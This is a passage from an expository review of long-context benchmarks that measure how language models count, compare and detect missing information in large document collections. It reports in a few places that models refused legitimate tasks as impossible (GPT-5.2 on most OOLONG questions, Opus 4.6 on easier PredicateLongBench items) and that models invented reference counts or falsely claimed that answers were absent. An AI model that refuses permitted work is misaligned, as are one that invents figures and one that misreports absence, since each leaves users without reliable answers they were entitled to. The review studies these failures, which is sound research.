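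Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a similar failure in Llama-3.2-1B to a late processing block. When the list contains the word "apple" ten times, the model answers 8. A probe can read the correct count in nearly every layer, but the late block replaces it with 8. Switching off this block changes the answer, so the block helps cause the error. Putting commas between the words corrected the count in two of the three models that failed this test.

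These results seem to conflict with the blurred states that Shan and colleagues describe, but some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the count. They often score probes by R², which is 1 when the estimates are perfect. A probe of Qwen3-8B reached 0.91 on Shan and colleagues' long texts. For these counts, even that high a score implies a typical error of about 0.7 records, so rounding would give the exact number only about half the time. This agrees well with the 46% from their matching test.

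The length and difficulty of the task also matter. The exact count was available inside the model for Garcia's short passages, but only a rough count was available for texts of 10,000 tokens. Dai and Fan found both problems in six open models. Below a model's capacity, a probe of the early layers recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Above that capacity, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true count but was too weak to give an exact number. In the last layer, the signal fell as the true count rose.

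This is a substantial change from their first version, which reported that the internal count disappeared when the model began to fail. They also weakened a claim that counting competes with other tasks for the same limited resource. When they repeated the experiment, only one type of additional task per model reduced counting capacity more than the control tasks did.

So the models can fail in at least two ways. A model may represent the exact count internally but not output it, and better training might fix that. It may also represent the count only approximately, in which case getting an exact total requires another method, such as listing the items or counting them with code.

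### From city scores to ordinary documents

All the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from open models, because researchers cannot inspect the states of Claude or GPT. Shan and colleagues studied two small models, Garcia's and Venkatesh's studies also used small models, and the six models Dai and Fan studied have at most 120 billion parameters. The leading commercial models may count differently.

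They probably also make fewer errors per step. Claude Mythos 5's nearly perfect lists in GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens suggest its g is well below 0.01 for items it can match exactly. But even with g = 0.001, a model would get a total of 1,240 exactly right less than a third of the time.

The planted records are unusually easy to recognise because they all use the same wording, which is unrelated to the surrounding essay. A model can find them by literal matching, as it can the edges in GraphWalks. The official, by contrast, has to decide whether a comment that supports the rule's aim but objects to its cost counts as opposition. A wrong decision changes the total just as a missed comment does, so g would also have to cover errors of judgement.

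Irrelevant items can make counting harder even when no judgement is involved. Dai and Fan mixed the target item with others and asked their six open models to answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at counts the models handled easily when every item was the same. One of Venkatesh's models, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly counted a list of ten apples but still answered 10 when a banana replaced one in the middle.

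## Totals and comparisons over large collections of text

To test counting that requires judgement, researchers can use short texts that people have already sorted into categories, which gives them the correct totals. Bertsch and colleagues did this for one half of their OOLONG test. The other half uses transcripts of a role-playing game.

### Short texts with hidden labels

The first half, OOLONG-synth, draws on ten public collections. They include phone messages marked as spam or genuine, news headlines sorted into four topics, and film reviews marked as positive or negative. To make one long text, a program picks items from a single collection, gives each a date and a user number, and joins them. It leaves out the labels, so the model has to work them out. A text of 128,000 tokens can hold roughly 320 film reviews or 1,350 headlines.

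The questions come in three kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Counting | Which topic is the most common? How many headlines are about sport? |
| User | Which user sent the most spam? |
| Timeline | In which month did sports headlines first outnumber business headlines? |

There are 400 test questions at each length, from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The program also varies the mix of labels, so a model can't do well by assuming, for example, that half of all reviews are positive.

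Bertsch and colleagues wanted each item to be easy to label by itself, so they had two weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every item and dropped the items that both got wrong. This removed less than 1% of each collection. Many of the dropped items had incorrect labels, such as a complaint about failed log-ins that was labeled as a positive review. The filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the official's job, since the official can't discard comments that are hard to classify.

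### Dice rolls in game transcripts

The second half, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which friends play Dungeons & Dragons, rolling dice to decide what happens and casting spells. Fans who ran the website CritRoleStats counted the rolls and spells in each episode by hand and checked each other's work. Their records provide the answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode has or which spell came second. Each text contains 1 to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

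These transcripts are much harder to split into separate items. In one passage, the players shout numbers while they work out who moves first, and a reader has to realise that only seven rolls took place. In another, a player takes back a roll and rolls again, and the two count as one.

Since the fans' figures are online, a model could in theory have memorised them. Bertsch and colleagues asked three newer models 100 of the questions without the transcripts. The best run got six right, and those looked like lucky guesses.

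### Scores fall as the text grows

In the revised results of the OOLONG paper, Gemini 3 Pro scores 62.4% on the labelled texts. This supersedes the finding in the first version, from November 2025, that no model reached 50% at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Labelled texts, 8,000 tokens | Labelled texts, 32,000 | Labelled texts, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
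| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 58.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 25.4% |

All five models do worse on longer texts, but they lose accuracy at very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4 is 11 points behind GPT-5 at 8,000 tokens and slightly ahead of it at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the second-best score on short labelled texts and nearly the worst on long ones, but it does well on the transcripts. A score at one length, or on one kind of text, is therefore weak evidence of which model would do best with the official's 400,000 tokens of comments.

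### Models released in 2026

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on questions from both RULER and OOLONG-synth, so retrieval and aggregation can be compared in the same model. GPT-5.4 read each text whole, at medium reasoning. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tests.

| Text length in tokens | RULER | OOLONG-synth | Random guessing on OOLONG-synth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
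| 10,000 | 95.4% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| 40,000 | 95.4% | 60.0% | 18.4% |
| 160,000 | 92.9% | 55.6% | 19.1% |
| 320,000 | 95.4% | 47.9% | 16.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored as well on RULER at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000, but its OOLONG score fell by a third over the same range. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions per length, so each question is worth more than three points and small differences mean little. The overall decline is too large and steady to be due to chance alone.

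GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be the newest model with a published score for reading OOLONG texts directly. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 64% on 50 questions from OOLONG-synth at 128,000 tokens. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so this score is not clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro's. In OpenAI's own MRCR tests, the same model scored 91.5% with texts two to four times as long. When Pham and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools to work through the text, it scored between 70% and 86%.

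They also wrote a test that resembles the official's insurance question. The model reads about 120,000 tokens on 160 people and has to list everyone who meets three to five conditions. For example, someone described as fond of watermelon meets the condition of enjoying fruit, but someone who only owns a watermelon-scented candle doesn't. Exactly five people meet all the conditions, and a list with any error scores zero. Reading the text directly, GPT-5.6 Sol got 58% of the lists right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 12% and GLM-5.3 none. These results are worse than Mythos 5's nearly perfect lists on GraphWalks, but the models differ, and so do the tasks, because GraphWalks needs only literal matching.

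Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same test. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.2% when given the whole text, well above the 46.4% in the table, although the texts average 629,000 tokens. The questions come from OOLONG's validation set, which uses only two of the ten collections, and the texts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, so some are very short.

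*TrajLong* (2026), a study of how to train models on long texts, reports a score of 78.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking. Bertsch and colleagues report an average of 55.3% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap probably comes from the choice of questions and settings rather than from the models. In *TrajLong*, taking the best of three attempts at each question raised the Flash model's score to 91.0%, so it must often have answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

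Kimi K3 has the highest score, 88.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a general test of reasoning across documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The test is not designed to measure accuracy on totals over thousands of items, so a high score doesn't show that a model can compute them reliably.

### Labelling the items or combining them

A wrong total on OOLONG could mean that the model mislabelled some items, or that it labelled them well but miscounted. To separate the two, Bertsch and colleagues reran the test with the correct label printed next to every item, so a model only had to find the relevant items and add them up.

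This helped surprisingly little, raising the scores of the four models tested by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. If small labelling errors were piling up, the gain should have grown with the length of the text, but it didn't do so consistently. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, gained no more than GPT-5 did. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding and combining the items, not classifying them.

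The conclusion fits the experiments with planted city scores, where models miscounted records that needed no interpretation. But two features of the test bias the result in this direction. The filter had already removed the items most likely to cause labelling errors, and a model's score barely changes if correct labels reduce the error in its total from 30 to 20. Labelling could matter much more for comments that are hard to classify.

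In a similar experiment on the transcripts, giving the models information about the game also made little difference. Some questions are easier for someone who knows the game, such as how many of the spells were cantrips (the simplest kind), so Bertsch and colleagues provided the level of each spell and a description of each type of roll. GPT-5 gained 3.5 points on single episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6.

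GPT-5 scored lower when it searched the transcripts than when it read them in full. Using keyword searches and code for up to five steps, it scored 16 points lower for one episode and 18 points lower for two. Search works well when one passage holds the answer, but counting rolls requires finding every one, and players often announce a roll by saying only a number.

Code alone can't solve OOLONG's labelled texts either, because no simple program can tell whether a review is positive. By contrast, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models that learned to write short programs for MRCR and GraphWalks, and these programs still worked on much longer texts.

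### Which comparisons are hardest

On the labelled texts, models did worst on timeline questions, partly because working out whether one date falls before or after another is harder than matching a user number. The small size of the groups probably matters too. Dates in OOLONG span about 40 months, so 1,350 headlines average about 34 a month, or eight or nine per topic. To find the first month in which sport outnumbered business, a model needs accurate counts for many small groups, and a single error can change the answer.

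A model can make far more errors and still correctly identify the most common label in the whole text. If 600 headlines are about sport and 400 about business, it could mislabel dozens and still name the right topic. In the official's collection, 1,240 of 2,000 comments oppose the rule, so a model would have to miss 240 of them before it no longer found a majority opposed. But the week in which opposition first overtook support might depend on two or three comments.

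The hardest transcript questions were about frequency, such as which number was rolled most often. A fair die gives every number the same chance, so the most common numbers are often only a roll or two apart, and picking the right one can require a nearly exact count.

### Answers that never arrive

Some of the low scores come from models that gave no answer. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, is the most extreme case. In one example with only 21 pairs of sentences to classify, it discussed them one at a time and ran out of tokens on the twentieth, before it had counted anything. On the labelled texts it scored between 12% and 14% at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is probably worse than random guessing. It scored 47.9% on a single transcript, even though a transcript is much longer than those 21 pairs. In the transcript example that Bertsch and colleagues print, it went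 straight to the relevant moments and answered briefly.

The Gemini models had the same trouble with longer texts. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance without returning an answer on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. The texts filled only a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window, so its problem was the limit on output, not input. Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have scored above 55% at that length, even with perfect answers to the other questions.

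Gemini 3 Pro ran out of tokens on only 11.8% of the questions at 512,000 tokens, and its score went up slightly. Bertsch and colleagues don't know why. Neither model ran out of tokens on the transcripts, which helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on them. Newer models with higher output limits may run out less often.

More reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano at high and low reasoning effort, and the higher setting helped on shorter texts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

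GPT-5.2 usually failed for another reason: it declined, describing the task as impossible or impractical. The table breaks down all the questions at 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 15% | 68% |

GPT-5 gives more than twice as many correct answers as GPT-5.2 but three times as many wrong ones. Under the one-point penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues discuss, GPT-5 would score −9 per hundred questions and GPT-5.2 would score +2. A refusal is inconvenient, but it at least lets the official know to get the total some other way, while a confident wrong number comes with no warning.

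Bertsch and colleagues think GPT-5.2 would score higher, perhaps much higher, if it attempted more questions. If it attempted as many as GPT-5 and kept its current accuracy on those it attempts, it would score about 44% overall. This estimate is probably too high, since the questions it declines may well be harder.

### Good estimates with bad scores

OOLONG bases partial credit for counts on the absolute size of the error, which distorts the comparison between short and long texts. Suppose a model always counts about 3% too low, and the headlines are split evenly among the four topics. The table shows the score it would get for counting the sports headlines.

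| Text length in tokens | True count | Reported count | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 21 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | 84 | 81 | 0.42 |
| 128,000 | 338 | 328 | 0.06 |
| 512,000 | 1,351 | 1,310 | 0.00 |

This imaginary model is equally good at every length in the sense that matters to most readers of a summary, but its score still falls sharply. Some of the decline on real counting questions could therefore come from the scoring rule, and the published averages don't show how much.

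The scoring rule can't explain the whole decline, because most of OOLONG's question types ask for a label, a user, a date or a comparison rather than a number, and Bertsch and colleagues mark those answers right or wrong. It also doesn't explain the refusals and the answers cut short. But an OOLONG score doesn't give the size of a model's errors as a percentage, which readers need to judge whether the model can accurately report that "about 60% of comments oppose the rule".

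### Database questions about scientific articles

Other researchers have based their questions on database queries, which are short commands that can count, filter or sort thousands of records. An early example is HoloBench, released by Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani in 2024. They took existing sets of database questions and turned the records into text, so that a model had to find the answers by reading. One question asks for the names of wines and their grape types. The texts were artificial and went up to 64,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

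In *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real documents. They collected 662 scientific articles from eight subjects and combined them into texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. For each text, they built a small database of the articles' titles, authors and references. They wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language, and ran them to get the correct answers. A language model translated each query into an English question, such as "What is the highest number of authors that any single article has?"

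To check each translation from SQL into a question, the researchers had the model turn the question back into SQL and kept it only if both queries gave the same result. The test has 2,121 questions. People who answered a sample of 120 from the database tables matched the answer key 83% of the time, and the researchers judged three of the 120 questions ambiguous. Flawed questions may therefore account for a few percentage points of any model's error.

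The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores help show what makes the task hard, but not what the best current models can do. Li and colleagues tested each model on the full articles and then on the corresponding database tables, which average only about 2,000 tokens. All scores are for exact matches.

| Model | Full articles, 64,000 tokens | Full articles, 128,000 | Tables for the 64,000-token texts | Tables for the 128,000-token texts |
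| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 61.0% | 46.5% | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 53.3% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 26.0% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 11.7% | 69.3% | 53.8% |

The best model got more than half of the questions wrong even with 128,000 tokens of text, which contain fewer than six articles on average. With a million tokens, or about 46 articles, GPT-4.1 answered 2.5% of questions correctly.

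Supplying SciTrek's tables nearly doubled o4-mini's score at 128,000 tokens, whereas supplying the labels in OOLONG hardly helped. OOLONG's labels leave the model with the same long text and the same number of scattered items, while SciTrek's tables put every fact it needs in rows on a few pages. The tables also reduce the counting needed, because they list the number of authors and references for each article. Both results suggest that models have more trouble collecting facts across a long text than understanding each fact.

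The calculations are not trivial, however. Most of the open models that answered without reasoning scored between 21% and 47% on the smallest tables, even though those tables contained all the information needed. At 64,000 tokens of full text, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 5.4% and the reasoning version scored 53.3%.

### Sorting, citations and "not"

Most of the models that Li and colleagues examined closely did worse at sorting than at finding a total or a maximum. A typical sorting question asks for the number of words in each article's title, with the articles ordered by number of authors. A model has to collect two facts about each article, and one article in the wrong place makes the whole answer wrong. Extra training with rewards for correct answers raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 6% to 43% on totals and similar questions, but only from 0% to 22% on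 sorting.

Questions about references and citations had the lowest scores. Unlike a title, which is one line, a reference list can run for pages, and a model must count its entries before it can compare articles. Reasoning models often planned sensibly for such questions but then made up the number of references.

Li and colleagues also read through 60 questions that every model got wrong. Many of the open models had replied "NULL", which they had been told to use only when the text held no answer, even though these questions did have answers. This error was most common on questions that required picking out articles that met some condition.

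All the models had trouble with words such as "not" and "never". To answer one SciTrek question, a model must count the articles that are cited by others in the collection but do not cite any of them. It can count an article only after checking the entire reference list and finding no match.

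## Saying that something is absent, or that nothing else matches

When models replied "NULL" to SciTrek questions that had answers, they reported a false absence. The opposite error is fabrication. A common way to prevent fabrication is to tell the model that it may say the answer isn't there, but this can cause false absences even in the simplest needle test.

### Permission to answer "none"

In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) adapted RULER to 26 languages and called the result ONERULER. In its simplest task, one sentence added to a book gives the "magic number" for some word, and the model must report that number. Kim and colleagues also told the models to answer "none" if no such number exists.

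At 128,000 tokens, average accuracy was 32% lower with the extra instruction than without it, although the instruction should make no difference because the number is always present in this task. Many of the wrong answers were that the number was absent, and OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, was especially prone to this error.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes models too cautious, or that developers trained the models on needle tests that always had an answer, but they didn't test either explanation. If the second is right, models score nearly perfectly on ordinary needle tests partly because they have learned that there is always something to find.

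o3-mini's trouble was not limited to languages it rarely saw in training. Across all the needle tasks at 128,000 tokens, it scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish. Each language used a different book, so the English book may simply have been harder to search.

ONERULER also has a task in which "none" is correct. The book gives magic numbers for four words, and the question asks for the number of a fifth. Models often made the opposite error and returned one of the four numbers. Even when the right number was in the text, some models answered with an unrelated number from the story. For example, the small model Qwen2.5 7B, given a German novel, answered 1600 because a character lives 1,600 metres above sea level.

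The scores leave out refusals and answers that ran out of tokens, which overstates the accuracy of any model that often failed in those ways. The main comparison also covered only older models (o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four open models), so the 32% is a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose. Still, the result shows that a needle test without a "none" option can miss a serious weakness.

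### Telling a model not to make things up

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured both errors in the same texts. They inserted invented facts about the characters into abridged versions of Honoré de Balzac's novels and gave the models 30 questions about each text. Some questions were about stated facts, some required an inference, and some were about things the text never mentioned.

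Each model answered under two sets of instructions. Both told it that if the text did not state an answer, it should give the most logical one it could clearly infer. The stricter set also told it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither stated nor implied, and included the line "Don't make it up."

The table shows accuracy on the longest texts, which filled each model's context window.

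| Model | Text length in tokens | Stated facts, standard | Stated facts, strict | Absent facts, standard | Absent facts, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

The strict instructions had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini. It fabricated answers to questions about absent facts 17 percentage points less often, but missed questions about stated facts 17 points more often. Its accuracy on inferences fell from 88% to 68%.

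The tradeoff was much better on shorter texts. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stated facts fell from 96.4% to 90.3%, while its accuracy on absent facts rose from 74.1% to 89.8%. Someone who tried the strict instructions on a short document might therefore conclude that they barely reduce accuracy on stated facts, and then miss many more of those facts in a long one.

General caution can also inflate a model's score on absent facts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili spread ten facts through full-length texts in nine arrangements. In two of these arrangements, the strict instructions cut GPT-5 mini's score on stated facts from 60% to zero and raised its score on absent facts to 100%. Each percentage comes from only ten questions, but a drop from six correct answers to none is unlikely to be chance.

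The reliability of a "Not mentioned" reply also depends on how often the text contains the answer. Suppose the official asks GPT-5 mini 100 questions under the strict instructions, and the model is as accurate as it was on the longest Balzac texts and replies "Not mentioned" whenever it fails to report a stated fact.

| Questions with an answer in the text | Correct "Not mentioned" replies | False "Not mentioned" replies | Share of these replies that are correct |
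| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 100 | 81 | 3 | 97% |
| 50 of 100 | 45 | 14 | 76% |
| 90 of 100 | 9 | 25 | 26% |

So the same reply from the same model could be almost certainly right or probably wrong. The calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since some of GPT-5 mini's failures may have been wrong answers rather than false claims that the information was absent. But if the official has good reason to expect the hospital gave a cost estimate, a single "Not mentioned" should not change their mind.

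All four models are from 2025. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose them because companies use such low-cost models for high-volume work. GPT-5 mini also graded the answers, including its own. A person regraded 60 of them and gave the same grade on 59, so the grading is unlikely to explain the results.

### Finding lines that have disappeared

In both of those studies, the question specifies what to look for, but in AbsenceBench the model has to work out which lines are missing from the shortened copy. The best of the 14 models that Fu and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 71.2, even though the texts are short.

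| F1 score | Poems | Number sequences | Software changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, with reasoning | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |

Models were much better at spotting added lines than removed ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and software changes, three models had F1 scores of about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the software. Their scores for finding removed lines were 56.9% lower on average.

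This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between additions and omissions. A line about Harry Potter stands out in software, so a model can spot it without comparing the two versions. Inserting an ordinary line of code would have been a fairer test.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because more omissions leave longer gaps, and a model that has found the start of a gap can keep copying from the original until the two versions match again. If so, the official should worry most about the agency dropping just one or two of the 2,000 comments.

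Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% for the two models tested with and without it, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 5.7 times as many reasoning tokens as the original text contained. At that rate, checking the official's 400,000 tokens of comments would take more than two million reasoning tokens.

The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed 14 models in June 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first at 71.2. Newer models may do far better, but the leaderboard doesn't show it.

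### Whether attention can register a gap

Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier parts of a text. For each token it processes, a model computes a query, a list of numbers representing what would be useful to find. It compares the query with a key, a similar list, for each earlier token and draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line leaves no tokens, so there are no keys at the gap for the model to attend to.

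To test this idea, Fu and colleagues marked every gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Averaged over three models and both markers, F1 rose by 35.7%. With the "missing line" marker, it rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini.

These gains are what the hypothesis predicts, but the markers also make the task much shorter. Instead of comparing the two texts from beginning to end, a model can go to each marker, read the line just before it, find that line in the original and copy the one that follows. This would also be easier for a person, who doesn't read with the same attention mechanism.

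Two other results suggest that gaps are only part of the problem. Even with the gaps marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 on software changes was only 64.9. A gap in a list of numbers also contains no more tokens than a gap in software, yet with reasoning the same model scored 96.0 on the numbers and 40.0 on the software.

Attention can also indicate that some tokens are absent. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so when one token gets more, the others get less. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes an internal signal activated by a particular combination of tokens. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from one of those tokens and weakens the signal, so a strong signal is partial evidence that "twitter" is absent.

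The study looked for such rules only in a model's first attention layer, and the relevant combinations occurred in a small share of its examples. But it still disproves the strongest form of the hypothesis, that attention cannot represent absence at all, because it shows that a model can learn to respond to the absence of a specific word. Noticing that something is missing without knowing what it might be is much harder.

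### Turning one question into many

One way round this problem is to list what the text should contain and then look for each item. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using the kind of notes that AI software drafts from medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct version and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact, such as a drug allergy, in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

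Important facts missing from a note about a conversation are harder to detect than the omissions in AbsenceBench. The note summarises the conversation in different words and can properly leave some of it out, so comparing the two line by line would not reveal which important facts are missing.

Fox and colleagues had a model read the transcript and judge each note. They tried eight set-ups, which differed in whether the model was told to check for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged the note once or eight times. Counting ties as half, the model rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, depending on the set-up, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Random guessing would score 50%.

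In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The table shows how often different methods flagged a note under these conditions.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best set-up that scored the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check facts, with ample reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

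Checking a list was clearly better, but even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to judging each fact separately.

The test might favour this approach, since Fox and colleagues also built it by listing facts from the transcripts. But a simpler method, which used different prompts and another model to extract the facts, told the two notes in a pair apart just as well. This makes it less likely that the improvement comes from how they built the test.

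Some of the improvement came from reasoning. The eight set-ups didn't use reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens. When Fox and colleagues gave the single list-and-check prompt more room to reason, its success at telling paired notes apart rose from 55% to 67%. But lack of reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap between missing and altered facts. A Gemini model that did reason was right for 95% to 96% of the pairs with added or altered facts and 55% to 68% of the pairs with missing facts.

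These results support the practical claim of the attention hypothesis, that models do better with something specific to look for. They can't show that attention is the cause, because Fox and colleagues observed only the models' answers. People may not have the same weakness. In an experiment Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

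### Any match, or all of them

A model asked for any one match can stop at the first, but a model asked for all of them, as in the parents task of GraphWalks, must also rule out everything else.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, isolated the effect of asking for all matches instead of any one. They gave models lists of random 12-letter strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long. One version of the question asked for any five strings in a row that met five conditions in order, such as starting with or containing certain letters. The other asked for all such runs. Every list had exactly one, so both versions had the same correct answer.

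In a third version, about a quarter of the strings were decoys that met one of the conditions.

| Model | Any run | All runs | All runs, with decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 95% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 93% | 59% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 91% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning | 87% | 99% | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 73% | 2% |
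| MiniMax 2.7 | 50% | 30% | 0% |

Asking for all runs lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by two points, which could easily be chance because each figure comes from 100 lists. It lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 34 points, or 71 with low reasoning, which is too much to be chance. Opus 4.6 scored higher when asked for all runs only because it sometimes refused to answer the easier question, and those refusals account for all 13 of its failures there.

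Jain and Velingker ran a similar comparison with alphabetical order. Opus 4.6 found a run of five words in alphabetical order 97% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 62% of the time. When the models were asked for the longest alphabetical run, which requires ruling out a longer one anywhere in the list, their accuracy fell to 23% and 12%, respectively.

### Scattered decoys and limited output

In the alphabetical task, the decoys were eight runs with a single pair of words out of order. With the decoys scattered through the list of random strings, no model scored above 2%. With the decoys next to the correct run, Opus 4.6 scored 98%, GPT-5.4 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%, all with high reasoning, and each did at least as well as it had without decoys.

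This suggests that the models can usually distinguish a decoy from the target when they examine it. Jain and Velingker think a cluster of nearly sorted runs also stands out from the rest of the list, so it shows the model where to look. That would explain why some scores were higher with clustered decoys than with none.

Scattered decoys lowered accuracy much less in lists of words taken from real documents. Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. The collapse to nearly zero therefore depends partly on the use of random strings. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, which probably makes the spelling of a meaningless string hard for them to check.

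Most of the failures happened because the models ran out of output tokens. Jain and Velingker capped each response at 16,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can write. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the plain alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. Its accuracy also rose on the harder versions, but remained much lower on all of them than on the plain one. The scores in the table therefore reflect a tight token limit, and some would be higher without it.

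A higher output limit did not always help. Jain and Velingker raised the limit to 64,000 tokens for five questions on which Opus 4.6 had run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

The number of items mattered as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 items instead of 26,000 into a list of the same token length, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even with the larger output limit. For the official, this suggests that 2,000 short comments could be harder to check exhaustively than 200 long ones with the same total length.

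Claude Mythos 5's nearly perfect lists in GraphWalks are more encouraging, but Mythos 5 is a newer model and GraphWalks has no deliberate decoys. The official's comments contain natural decoys, such as "premium service" or "we want to ensure".

### What each test says about "no comment mentions insurance"

These tests are relevant to different questions that the official might ask.

| Test | What the model has to establish | Similar question about the comments |
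| --- | --- | --- |
| ONERULER and the Balzac texts | Whether a particular fact is there | Did the hospital give a cost estimate? |
| AbsenceBench | Which lines are missing from a copy | Which of Monday's comments were gone on Friday? |
| Medical notes | Which unnamed facts a summary leaves out | Does this summary omit anything important? |
| PredicateLongBench | That nothing else meets the conditions | Is this the only comment that mentions insurance? |

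None of these benchmarks tests exactly whether a model can tell that a topic is absent from thousands of ordinary documents. AbsenceBench, the best known, is probably the least relevant because the model is told what to look for. The false reports of absence in ONERULER and the Balzac texts, and the effect of scattered decoys, are therefore better guides.

A model wrongly reports that no comment mentions insurance only if it misses every comment that does. Suppose it misses each one 28% of the time, the rate at which GPT-5 mini missed stated facts in the longest texts under the strict instructions. If the misses are independent, the chance of a false "no" is 28% with one relevant comment, about 2% with three and about 0.2% with five. But a model that fails to connect deductibles with insurance could miss all five comments because of that, so the misses may not be independent.

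So a "no" is much better evidence that insurance is not a common theme than it is that nobody raised it. Reading a random sample of comments by hand has the same limitation.

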